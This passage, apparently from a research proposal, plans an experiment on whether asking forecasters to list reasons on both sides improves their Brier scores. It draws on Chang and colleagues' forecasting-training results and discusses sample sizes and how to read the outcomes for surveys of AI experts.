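The effect sizes are based on the scores that Chang and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

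The scenario training in the first year is the closest thing to a scored test of a two-sided prompt. Its lessons included questioning one's own view, exploring assumptions and considering the best and worst plausible cases. It worked as well as the probability training, which taught people to look up how often similar events had happened. In later years the project combined the two, so the later scores can't show how much each contributed.

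In the fourth year, forecasters recorded which lessons they had used. Those who compared the question with similar past events were more accurate, and those who drew on other perspectives were less accurate. Forecasters may have turned to other perspectives mainly on questions they found confusing, so this is only weak evidence against considering the opposite, but it doesn't support the technique either.

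Typing two reasons into a box will probably have less effect than an hour's training. If the prompt's effect were 0.14, half the training's weakest effect, the experiment would need about 800 people per group, before any adjustment for their first estimates. Chang and colleagues also scored only forecasters who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. With ten questions, luck would play a larger part in each person's score, and the measured effect would be smaller still. The panel could address this by repeating the experiment every month and combining the results, provided that people stayed in the same group throughout.

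### Results for and against

The strongest evidence for the prompt would be a better Brier score for the two-sided group than for people who were simply asked twice, both when first estimates were too high and when they were too low. An improvement of 6%, the smallest that the training achieved, would be worth a few minutes' work. For forecasters who average 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale, that would lower the score by 0.012. If the gain held among people who had stated their estimates many times, it would answer the main objection to using the prompt on AI experts.

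If the two-sided group changed its answers but its scores stayed the same, the prompt would be adding noise. A worse result would be for the two halves of the one-sided group to move apart by similar amounts regardless of the outcomes. Respondents would then be following the question, and the results of any AI survey that used a one-sided prompt would reflect the prompt's wording.

Listing reasons on both sides should also widen people's ranges if they had been overconfident, and the truth should then fall inside those ranges more often. If the ranges got narrower, the exercise might have backfired, the way long lists of reasons did in the hindsight studies.

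Finding no difference between the groups would be the hardest result to interpret. With 92 people in each group, the prompt could still be producing a useful improvement, as large as the training's. If there were 900 in each group, the same result would be good evidence that AI experts should spend those minutes on something else, such as checking how often similar forecasts have come true.
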